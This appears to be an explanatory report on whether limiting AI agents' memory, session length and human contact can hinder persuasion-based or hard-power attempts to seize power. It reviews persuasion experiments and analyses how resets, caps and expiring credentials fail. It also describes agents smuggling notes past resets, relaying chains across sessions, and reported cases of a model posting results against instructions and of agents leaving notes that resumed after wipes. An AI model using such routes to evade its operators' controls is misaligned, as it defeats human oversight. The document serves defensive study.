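# Limiting memory, persistence and sustained human contact for AI agents

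## What is being limited, and what is it meant to prevent?

An AI agent is an AI model running in software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as using tools, editing files and sending messages. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some safety proposals limit the agent's continuity without changing the model. Continuity here means how much the agent carries over from one stretch of work to the next, and how long it deals with the same person. These limits are meant to make it harder for an agent to win people over gradually or carry out a long plan to seize power, because it would start afresh each time with new people.

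Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on where an agent's continuity comes from. Very little of it comes from the model.

A language model reads a stretch of text, produces a continuation, and retains nothing of the exchange. A chat feels continuous because the surrounding software keeps the transcript and sends all of it back with every new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, calls the interface "stateless" for this reason. It also notes that developers can write Claude's earlier replies themselves, and the model will continue from them. A newer option, still in beta, has Anthropic's servers hold the transcript between messages, though the model itself still retains nothing and a conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

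*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the arrangement in symbols. An agent has four parts: the model $\pi_\theta$, a memory store $\mathcal{M}$, a function $\mathcal{R}$ that retrieves from the store, and a function $\mathcal{W}$ that writes to it. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, retrieves whatever in the store seems relevant, $c_t = \mathcal{R}(o_t, \mathcal{M})$, and draws its next action from

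$$a_t \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid [s_t; c_t; h_t])$$

with $h_t$ standing for the recent history and $s_t$ for the agent's standing instructions. It may then write a record of the step back into $\mathcal{M}$. The square brackets hold all the text the model has to go on, so a limit on continuity has to work by changing what gets into them. Someone can wipe $h_t$, or delete from $\mathcal{M}$, or stop $\mathcal{W}$ from writing. The awkward term is $o_t$. Observations come from the world, and the world keeps whatever the agent has already done to it.

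### The layers of memory

The shortest-lived layer is the context, the text a model can read at a given moment, which is its only working memory. Long tasks overflow the context, and the usual remedy is to replace the older part of the transcript with a summary. A session is one continuous run of an agent, from an empty context to the point where the software discards that context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a more durable setup that keeps a complete log of events outside the context, so a restarted agent can continue from the last entry. (Anthropic calls that log the "session", a broader use of the word than the one here.) If an operator clears the context but the agent can still reread such a log, the agent loses access to very little.

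Persistent memory consists of notes or records kept outside the model that the software loads into later sessions. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, separates factual memory, which records what an agent has learned from users and surroundings, from experiential memory, which makes it better at its tasks. The distinction matters for persuasion because factual memory can hold what a particular person cares about, while experiential memory can hold which approach got someone to agree last time, a lesson that may carry over to other people.

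Files and tools hold a third layer, outside state, which few people would call memory. It consists of the effects of an agent's work that remain even if the agent remembers nothing, such as edited documents, accounts, money and people the agent has already persuaded. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) for August 25 describe further examples: a browser that may stay signed in to a website for future tasks, and scheduled tasks that start when an email arrives or a colleague posts a message.

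A user profile is a kind of persistent memory about a person, whereas the notes above might concern only a task. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT compiles one through a background process that reads across many past conversations, synthesises what seems relevant and keeps it current. For example, the process updates a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore once the trip is over. The profile can also draw on more than chat. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the US think tank New America, gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks an assistant to find a physical therapist and later applies for disability accommodations, when the agent brings up the earlier request unprompted. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) distinguishes the visible memory that a service shows its users from internal memory that may stay hidden.

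The deepest layer is the weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model runs. If a company trains its next model on past conversations, every copy of that model may retain traces of them. Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has separate settings for what it remembers about a user and whether OpenAI may train on the chats, and that turning one off does not change the other.

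### One agent, two sessions

Suppose an engineer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a company's billing records to a new database. Anthropic's published documentation for the tool lets readers trace what carries over.

On Monday the engineer opens a session. The agent's context starts fresh, and the software fills part of it with instruction files that people at the company have written. Later the engineer corrects the agent, telling it that the tests need a local copy of the database, and the agent saves that as a note for itself. It keeps four kinds of notes, covering the user's role and preferences, corrections, the state of the project, and where to find outside information. It doesn't save anything it could work out again from the code. By evening the agent has moved half the records, considered and dropped a second design, and sent the engineer a message explaining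 the choice.

On Tuesday the engineer opens a new session, again with a fresh context. The software loads the instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of an index to the agent's notes. The detailed notes stay on disk until the agent opens them. The agent can no longer see Monday's conversation. It has also lost the reasoning behind the rejected design and anything it noticed about the engineer, unless it wrote them down. The half-moved database is still there, and the engineer still has an opinion of the agent, which may have improved during Monday's session.

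All that is ordinary operation. A strict session reset would also withhold the agent's notes, leaving only the instructions that people wrote and whatever Tuesday's agent could find by looking around. The agent might still be able to continue its work. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as saying that in long projects "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." The company's engineers addressed this with plain files. An account from the conference series AI Engineer (2026) lists a feature list, a progress file, a code repository, a setup script and flags recording which features pass their tests. With these, an agent that remembers nothing can take over half-built software. An agent with something to hide could use the same method, but it would also need somewhere to keep the files where nobody looks.

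### Two routes to power and four limits

These limits are meant to address the risk that a capable agent might come to pursue power its operators never meant it to have. It could do this by two broad routes, persuasion and hard power. On the persuasion route, an AI gains power mainly by getting people to believe or do what it wants. It might talk an administrator into granting access, or become such a trusted adviser that its preferences turn into policy. On the hard-power route, an AI gains power mainly through hacking, resources, infrastructure or force. It might copy itself onto machines that nobody monitors and build up money and computing capacity there. Real plans could mix the two, since an AI could get the same access by stealing a password or by persuading an administrator.

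Limiting an AI agent's continuity might hinder both gradual persuasion and campaigns of hacking and accumulation, because it takes away some of what each needs. Gradual persuasion needs continued contact with particular people, because trust takes time to build and an adviser that forgets its client can't tailor its advice much. A campaign of hacking and accumulation needs stored state and accumulated progress, because each step depends on the last and the agent has to know what it has already done.

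Both premises are open to doubt. One good conversation may be enough to persuade someone, and the progress of a hard-power plan may be stored outside the agent, where limits on its memory have no effect. Whether persuasion needs a long acquaintance depends on how predictable and steerable people are to a capable AI, which might be called human tractability. If people are very tractable, a brief encounter is enough, and breaking up long relationships does little to prevent persuasion. If they are hardly tractable, an agent gains little even from knowing them for years. Limits on contact matter most if tractability is somewhere in between, so that people can be steered, but only slowly. Nobody knows whether this is the case.

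Four limits follow from the argument:

- A session reset ends a session and starts the next one without what the agent had accumulated.
- A memory audit is an inspection of what an agent stores or retrieves, by people or by another model, with power to delete it.
- A restriction on long-running relationships caps how long, or how intensively, an agent may deal with the same person.
- Contact rotation changes which people an agent deals with, so that no pairing lasts long.

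The first two measures act on records and the last two on people. A cap ends a relationship, whereas rotation passes the agent to someone new. Rotation suits a workplace better than it would suit a lonely person using a companion app. All four measures have drawbacks for honest users. Because human tractability is so uncertain, it makes sense to look for no-regret defences, meaning those whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks whichever route proves more likely.

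### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes partly from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report describes advanced AI as a large and growing collection of services that perform tasks for people, whereas much earlier writing had pictured a single mind with goals of its own. Bounded tasks and bounded inputs are central to this account, and one section is titled "Restricting resources and information at boundaries constrains capabilities." Drexler also held that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still keep to a narrow task. Other researchers have disputed whether AI development would continue to follow this model, but the idea of controlling a system through what it receives, without having to understand its internal workings, applies directly to session resets.

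The more specific source is *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, January 2025). Episodic memory is the memory of particular events that one took part in, such as a trip to Paris, rather than of general facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. At the time, most AI models had little ability to store and retrieve a record of what they had done. DeChant expected that to change soon and wanted researchers to study the risks first.

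DeChant names four risks of giving agents memory. An agent might retain things its user would rather it forgot. Its behaviour would become less predictable, because nobody can know in advance which events it will store or how it will recombine them. It would gain situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, and might, for example, learn when safety audits happen and evade them. The fourth risk, deception, is the most relevant to plans to seize power. An agent can flatly deny everything without memory, but to carry out a deception in several stages it has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told people about it.

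DeChant offers thin evidence for the last point. In one experiment, researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to commit an illegal act in a simulation, and it deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning as when it had none. DeChant treats the scratchpad as a crude form of memory, but a scratchpad gives a model room to think during a task rather than a way to recall earlier sessions. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when an agent loses its notes between sessions. The logical point that a liar has to remember the lies doesn't depend on this experiment.

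DeChant did not conclude that agents should go without memory. A record of past actions helps people monitor an agent, control it and explain what it did, so an operator who destroys the record for safety also makes the agent harder to oversee. The operator can instead keep a full log for people to read while withholding notes from the agent. DeChant gives a reason to think this could work. An agent's own history is not on the internet or in a model's weights unless someone puts it there, whereas facts about the world are all over the internet, and researchers cannot yet reliably delete information from weights.

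DeChant proposes four principles for building such memory safely. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. The agent should not be able to edit them.

### How far memory has spread

Companies added memory to their assistants faster than the research programme advanced. OpenAI says ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024 and began drawing on past chats in April 2025. The company started rolling out its current memory system in June 2026. Claude could first recall earlier conversations in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that free users got the feature the following March. Google's Gemini uses past chats and, for some functions, a person's Gmail, photos and searches,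 according to Exame's *A nova fronteira da IA não é responder perguntas, mas lembrar* (2026). Both Claude and Gemini can import memories from rival assistants, so a user's profile can now remain in use after they leave the company that compiled it.

By November 2026, long-term memory was a standard feature of AI assistants, according to Jarin and colleagues. Of the seven assistants they list, only Mistral's does not have it on by default. The other six are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and the companion app Replika. They also cite earlier research that found users had not initiated 96% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory.

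Agents that do practical work have also gained memory. Claude Code writes its own notes by default when it runs on a user's machine, but not in most self-hosted setups. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) cites memory features for GitHub Copilot, Google's Antigravity and Vertex AI, and the agent OpenClaw.

Claude Code does well on the first three of DeChant's principles because its notes are plain text in a separate folder, which a user can read, change or delete. It fails the fourth because Claude writes the notes and can later rewrite or remove them. ChatGPT's background process also revises its own record by design, since a memory that never changes soon becomes outdated.

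Ordinary users can already get something close to a session reset. ChatGPT, which had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, offers a temporary chat that the user has to select each time. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* explains that, in its unpersonalised form, this chat neither draws on existing memories nor creates new ones, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons.

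## Does persuasion depend on repeated contact with the same person?

The case for limiting how long an agent deals with someone assumes that persuasion takes time. Most experiments on AI persuasion test this assumption fairly directly, because they involve a single conversation between strangers. Even if one conversation is enough to change someone's mind, repeated contact could still matter if the change fades and needs renewing.

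### What a stranger can do in one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes with either a model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a model or a human. The human persuaders included crowd workers, top performers from an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

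In the first two experiments, the models moved opinions about 13.9 points more than the control chat did. The debaters' effect was 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. The effect was 4.7 points for crowd workers and 6.9 for the canvassers, who were in the third experiment. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average. The researchers then let the debaters study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, but this made no statistically significant difference.

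The models seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote more. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all the conditions this number closely predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true. Slowing the models down also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned. Those ratings fell about twice as much as participants' sense of being understood.

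This weakens the case for session resets as a defence against persuasion, because the ability to produce many arguments quickly comes from the model's weights, which a reset doesn't change. Acquaintance may still help. All the persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. An agent can persuade someone without first earning their trust, but one that has earned it might do better than 13.9 points.

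### How much it helps to know the person

An agent with persistent memory can learn what a particular person cares about, and one would expect that to make its arguments more convincing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this in an earlier project with 19 models and 707 political issues. (The paper counts 76,977 participants across its experiments, but that figure counts responses. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number of people at more than 42,000.)

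The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They put a person's initial opinion, and the person's own explanation of it, in the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations labelled with that material plus nine facts such as age, gender and party. They also trained a second model on the same data to pick the reply that seemed most likely to persuade that person. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any experiment added more than 1 point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to imitate deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks open questions and swaps personal experiences, made it less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

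Argyle (2025) also found that tailoring a message to its reader made it little more persuasive than a single generic one. But Argyle found little benefit from letting people interact with the AI, whereas in the larger project a conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message did. This difference makes their matching results on personal data more interesting.

Still, a paragraph of opinion and nine demographic facts reveal much less about a person than the profile that ChatGPT compiles from months of chats. The best available study of real profiles is *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), published on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. In November 2026, 167 users in five US states put the same political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it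 off. Two AI judges rated the partisan slant of each answer. Memory changed the answers slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations beyond ChatGPT's ordinary variation from one run to the next. The answers may also have leaned towards the user's own party, but only by 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance.

That audit measured ChatGPT's answers rather than its users' opinions, and ChatGPT was not trying to persuade anyone. An agent with its own aim might use the same profile differently. Personal data may also be more useful for pressuring people than for arguing with them. Knowing that a colleague has gambling debts would help a blackmailer, but it won't help anyone argue for a railway policy. The experiments on personal data tested only its use in argument.

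### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people rated the same policies a second time, 5 to 10 months after the conversation (median 10 months). Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect could be very small, and the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance.

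More of the persuasive effect remains after a shorter period. The 2025 project followed up with people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Experiments during the 2024 US presidential election gave a similar figure. David Rand, who helped lead both lines of work, told the news agency AFP that about a third remained after a month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Rand added that social scientists rarely find effects that last even that long.

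One small experiment found that a chatbot's persuasive effect did not fade over two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued against their rating without disclosing that it was trying to change it. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later it was 6.8 among the 47 who came back. The paper describes this as a growing effect, but the further drop was not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that the effect held. Two weeks is a short time, and perhaps an opinion about a fictional manager lasts because nothing in daily life contradicts it, whereas opinions about government policy are often challenged.

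The best argument that persuading someone takes repeated contact is that the effects of persuasion fade. An agent that needs someone to stay persuaded for a year can't rely on one conversation.

### What repetition could add

A short calculation gives a sense of how much an agent could gain by coming back. Suppose each contact adds $E$ points to the shift in someone's opinion, and a share $r$ of whatever has built up survives until the next contact. Right after the $n$th contact, the total shift is

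$$x_n = r\,x_{n-1} + E = E\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

As the contacts continue, the effect settles into a cycle between a peak of $E/(1-r)$ just after each contact and a low of $rE/(1-r)$ just before the next.

We set $E$ to the 12.9 points from the June 2026 experiments. Their follow-up suggests an $r$ of about 0.15 for contacts about ten months apart, and the 2025 project suggests about 0.4 for contacts a month apart. These figures come from different models and participants, so the results in the table are rough.

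| Shift in opinion, in points | $r = 0.15$ | $r = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| After the first contact | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| After the second | 14.8 | 18.1 |
| After the third | 15.1 | 20.1 |
| Eventual peak | 15.2 | 21.5 |
| Eventual low, just before the next contact | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Repeated contact raises the peak effect, measured just after a conversation, less than one might expect, and nearly all of the gain arrives by the third conversation. The low, which is the effect remaining just before the next conversation, matters more to an agent that can't choose when it will need someone's support. With contact about once a month, the low rises from about 5 points before the second conversation towards 8.6, so the person never fully returns to their original view.

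All of this assumes that the tenth conversation adds as much as the first. Nobody has shown that, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. The assumption gives implausible results for frequent contact. If opinions faded at a constant rate, and 40% of a shift survived a month, then about 81% would survive a week, and weekly conversations would eventually move people by 68 points on a 100-point scale. The constant rate is also wrong, because it would leave about 0.01% of the shift after ten months, whereas the follow-up found 15%. Opinions seem to fall back quickly at first and then mostly settle.

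Later conversations probably change the person's view less, since they have already heard the best arguments and their view has less room left to shift. But later conversations could have more effect if the person grows attached to the agent over the weeks. The calculation can't show which effect is larger.

However, the formula also applies when different agents do the talking, which is a problem for the limits. A person who talks to a different agent every month, each one fresh from a session reset, ends up at the same plateau if all of them argue for the same thing. The agents wouldn't have to coordinate, because copies of one model share weights and may well share leanings. A session reset or a change of partner lowers the plateau only if familiarity was making each conversation more persuasive, or if the limit also reduces how often the person talks to copies of that model.

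The most relevant data don't settle whether familiarity makes each conversation more persuasive. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, who discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation and reported after each session how far their opinion had changed. Because every participant kept the same topic and model throughout, the data show how reported opinion change develops from week to week, but not whether a fresh model each week would have done as well. The models also had instructions to point out fallacies and keep their replies to about 100 words, which is very different from the rapid, fact-heavy style that works best. A better test would give half the participants a model that remembers them and the other half one that doesn't.

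### Eight weeks of covert argument

The longest experiment so far studied real chatbot use rather than a paid debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

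One open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument (0.034). On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shift was 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for the covert argument.

The two treatments differ in several ways at once, so this result does not prove that slow persuasion fails. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and someone who mostly wants recipes and help with spreadsheets gives it few chances. A small total effect is therefore compatible with a larger effect per chance. The open conversation also came last, so its effect had probably had less time to fade when the researchers measured it. The experiment did not compare a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions with one that forgot them, so we can't infer what a session reset would have changed.

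The chatbot's secrecy is another difference, though it probably doesn't explain much. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, included a version in which the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Belief in the conspiracy still fell by 9.1 points. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, though the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 6 points to a small increase. Instructing the AI to argue without evidence sharply weakened the effect. A more likely explanation is that the covert chatbot's users had not sat down to discuss the policy and read a long run of arguments about it.

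Even with these reservations, the result is evidence against the premise that persuasion depends on repeated contact. The covert chatbot had eight weeks of contact with the same person, which a cap on long relationships would prevent, and it had almost no effect. The effective treatment was a single conversation, and any cap short enough to prevent that would also prevent most of what people use AI for.

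### Changing an opinion and recruiting a person

An AI that wanted power might need an administrator to grant it access, a manager to sign a contract, or even someone to help it repeatedly and lie about it to colleagues. It would rarely need anyone to move 13 points on economic policy. Opinion surveys are therefore a poor guide to whether people would give an AI the kinds of help it would need.

Some evidence comes from small donations. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than the control group, or about 21p more each. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased giving by 6.6 points. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave out another £1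 and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI could also get people to sign petitions and donate to political causes. But success at changing opinions did not predict success at prompting action, and the fact-heavy style that changes the most minds was less effective at getting people to act. It is therefore unsafe to estimate the number of recruits from any figure for opinion change.

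Shopping choices are even easier to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 readers chose a real e-book to keep. When a chatbot was free to push sponsored titles, 61.2% of the readers picked one. Far more readers chose sponsored titles when the chatbot actively promoted them than when it only placed them first. This was true even of a version that warned readers beforehand and labelled the books "Sponsored".

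All of these acts required little of the participants. The experimenters didn't ask anyone to keep helping, or to risk a job or a prison sentence, and it is hard to imagine an ethics committee approving an experiment that did. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the £1 donation was low-stakes and that large or recurring donations might turn out differently. The choice about a second £1 comes closest to a test of repeated action, and its result suggests that one conversation doesn't turn people into lasting supporters. But nobody talked to the participants again before that second choice, whereas an agent with a plan presumably would.

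The fading of persuasion gives no protection if an agent needs only a single act. An administrator who grants access on Monday has still granted it, even if the reasons look weak by Friday. A continuing accomplice, however, has to stay convinced and may reconsider at each new risk, so an agent would plausibly need to keep up the relationship. A session reset might also get in the way, because an agent without memory loses track of its accomplice unless that person reminds it. The premise that persuasion needs continuity is therefore most believable for long-term recruitment, but there is almost no experimental evidence either way for that case.

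### The gap between the laboratory and the world

Even if AI models can out-argue world champions, there is little sign so far that they have had much effect on public life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found hardly any evidence of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, but the polls underestimated the Democrats by around four points in key races. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that had used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

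Laboratory studies may exaggerate the danger, which would explain the gap. Researchers pay participants to sit and read, but nobody pays voters to do that. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Once the researchers included the cost of reaching people, according to Simon, persuading one voter with AI cost between $48 and $75, a modest saving compared with $100 by traditional methods. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million AI-written text messages and got only about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages. Kalla and colleagues argue that survey experiments, including their own, probably overstate the risk to democracies because a chatbot can't force anyone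 into an openly persuasive conversation.

The election results are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the money went on advertisements rather than conversations, and some of the advertisements were too absurd to believe, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Experts told CNA that some covert attempts may have gone unnoticed. So many other things affect an election that a modest effect would be very hard to detect in the polling errors. The response rates are better evidence, but they measure how hard it is to get people's attention, not whether the arguments fail on people who are paying attention.

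On the other reading, the laboratory results are about right for people who are already paying attention. They may be a minority of voters, but they include most people who work with an AI agent. An engineer who uses an agent to move a company's billing records, for example, will read its explanation of a design choice because that is part of the job. A plan to seize power from inside a company might also need the cooperation of only two or three people, far fewer than the thousands of voters a campaign has to persuade and too few for an opinion poll to detect.

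The second reading seems more relevant to the risk these limits are meant to address. On that reading, the attention an agent gets in one sitting matters at least as much as the number of weeks it has been in contact with someone. But workplaces also differ from laboratories in ways that help the human resist persuasion. Someone rating a policy for a researcher loses nothing by agreeing, while an administrator who gets an odd request from an agent has rules to follow, colleagues to ask and a job to lose. Nobody has measured how persuasive an AI is under those conditions.

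## What does a session reset do to a plan that needs accumulated progress?

An AI that seeks power by hacking or gathering resources may have little need to persuade anyone, but it does need each day's work to build on the last. A session reset clears the agent's context, but most of what such a plan accumulates is outside the context and remains after the reset.

### What a plan has to carry forward

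Suppose an agent wants to copy itself onto machines that its operator doesn't monitor. It has to carry its goal, knowledge of its target, access, resources and half-finished work from one session to the next.

A reset erases a goal that arose during the session, perhaps because the agent misread a document or drew a strange conclusion late in a long task. It doesn't remove a goal that training put into the weights, since every new session runs on the same weights. In an intermediate case, the operator gives every session the same instructions, and the model's tendencies lead it from those instructions to the same bad idea each time. The agent doesn't need to remember its plan, because it can work it out again.

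General knowledge of the target, such as how a common type of database works, is also in the model's weights, so it survives a reset. But the agent loses specific knowledge, such as which servers nobody checks, unless it wrote it down. It can find this out again, but that takes time and gives the operator a second chance to notice the search.

An agent keeps most of its access after a session reset. An account stays open even if the agent no longer has the password, and if the operator's software gives every new session the same credentials, the agent loses no access. All of its money and computing capacity also remain, although the agent can't spend from an account it has no record of.

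A reset erases the reasoning behind half-finished work but leaves files, running programs and scheduled tasks in place, as with the half-moved billing records. Published work can also spread beyond anyone's control. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to report results only inside the company, but it posted them publicly. The company quickly withdrew the post, but several people had already seen it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 later built on the method and credited the source. Resetting the first model's session could not have prevented this spread.

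A reset hinders a hard-power plan mainly by erasing the agent's knowledge that the plan's assets exist and where to find them. That loss is real, but a few lines of text would repair it, so the strength of a reset depends heavily on whether a short note can get through. Whether an audit would catch such a note is a separate question.

### Four kinds of reset

Microsoft introduced the best-known turn cap in February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot declared love for users and made threats in long conversations. Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It limited people to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context at the end of each session. Within days it began to relax the limits. A turn cap suited that problem because the odd behaviour developed within the conversation and the chatbot could do little except search and reply. It suits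 agents less well because one request can now set off hours of work.

A time cap ends the session after a fixed period, whether or not the agent has finished, but on its own it leaves the files in place for the next session.

Operators can also delete the agent's work environment, which is often a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. This removes the files, the running programs and any notes the agent saved there. It also removes legitimate work, so the operator needs to export results first. The export can also contain notes, for example in a code comment or an oddly detailed progress report.

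Expiring credentials are passwords or digital keys that the operator issues and that stop working after a set time. They would hinder even an agent that remembered everything, but they achieve little if the software automatically issues new ones to the next session. They also don't affect access that the agent obtained by itself.

| Kind of reset | Context | Files in the work environment | Access the operator issued | Outside accounts, money and published work |
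|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | Erased | Remain | Remains | Remain |
| Time cap | Erased | Remain | Remains | Remain |
| Discarded environment | Remains unless the session also ends | Erased | Remains | Remain |
| Expiring credentials | Remains | Remain | Ends | Remain |

The methods are complementary, so an operator worried about hard-power plans would want to combine a time cap, a fresh environment and new credentials. Even then, the last column needs other controls, such as limits on spending and on what an agent can send out.

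Combining methods does not guarantee success either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in separate evaluation runs left notes that let others continue their work, and that this resumed within days of the company wiping earlier notes and revoking credentials. Such a clean-up removes what agents have gathered but doesn't reduce their ability to gather it again. Training on past sessions can also carry behaviour forward, and OpenAI thinks that cheating reinforced in training may have contributed to the models' conduct in those evaluations.

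### The longest chain of steps

A time cap can stop a plan outright if nothing carries over between sessions. Whether it does depends less on the total amount of work than one might expect.

A plan might take 200 hours of agent work. Many of the steps can run side by side, but some have to wait for the results of others, and the longest chain of dependent steps takes 20 hours. The operator caps every session at 8 hours and carries nothing over to the next. Twenty-five agents could supply 200 hours of work in one session, but the plan would still fail, even with a thousand agents, because the chain would be at least 12 hours short when the session ended and the next session would start it again from zero.

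In symbols, let $W$ be the total work, $L$ the longest chain, $C$ the cap and $s$ the agents' speed compared with today's. The plan can fit into one session only if

$$\frac{L}{s} \le C$$

and the number of agents doesn't appear in that condition at all. It does affect how long the remaining work takes. If $n$ agents share results immediately and never sit idle while a step is ready, a standard result in scheduling theory puts the finishing time $T$ between two bounds:

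$$\max\left(\frac{L}{s}, \frac{W}{ns}\right) \le T \le \frac{L}{s} + \frac{W-L}{ns}$$

If agents become four times faster, the chain takes 5 hours instead of 20, which fits under the 8-hour cap. The total work falls to 50 hours, so finishing within the cap takes at least 7 agents, and 15 are always enough. The cap stops working once agents are 2.5 times faster, even if the operator changes nothing.

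A cap in hours therefore allows more work as agents speed up. At four times the speed, an agent can do in an 8-hour session what used to take 32 hours, and the cap would have to be under 5 hours to block this plan again. The operator could cancel the effect of speed by capping steps instead of hours, but a more capable model may need fewer steps to reach the same point.

The example also assumes that nothing carries over between sessions, including from one agent to another. If sessions overlap and agents can message one another, an agent that starts in the seventh hour can take over from one that is about to stop, and three sessions in relay can cover the 20-hour chain. Saved files have the same effect without any overlap, apart from the time lost to restarts. Once progress can pass between sessions, the longest single step that an agent can't save partway through matters more than the length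 of the chain. If every step takes less than 8 hours, the cap only delays the plan.

### How long a task can agents complete?

An operator choosing a cap would want to know how much an agent can get done in one session. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a human expert needs. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes and that GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thought many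 people had read too much into that figure.

These figures shouldn't be compared directly with an 8-hour cap. A 16-hour horizon refers to 16 hours of human work, which an agent might finish in far less time, so a model with that horizon could do more than a full human working day's work in one session. A person working alone also does every step in sequence, so METR's hours correspond to the total $W$. The chain $L$, which determines whether a cap holds, could be much shorter.

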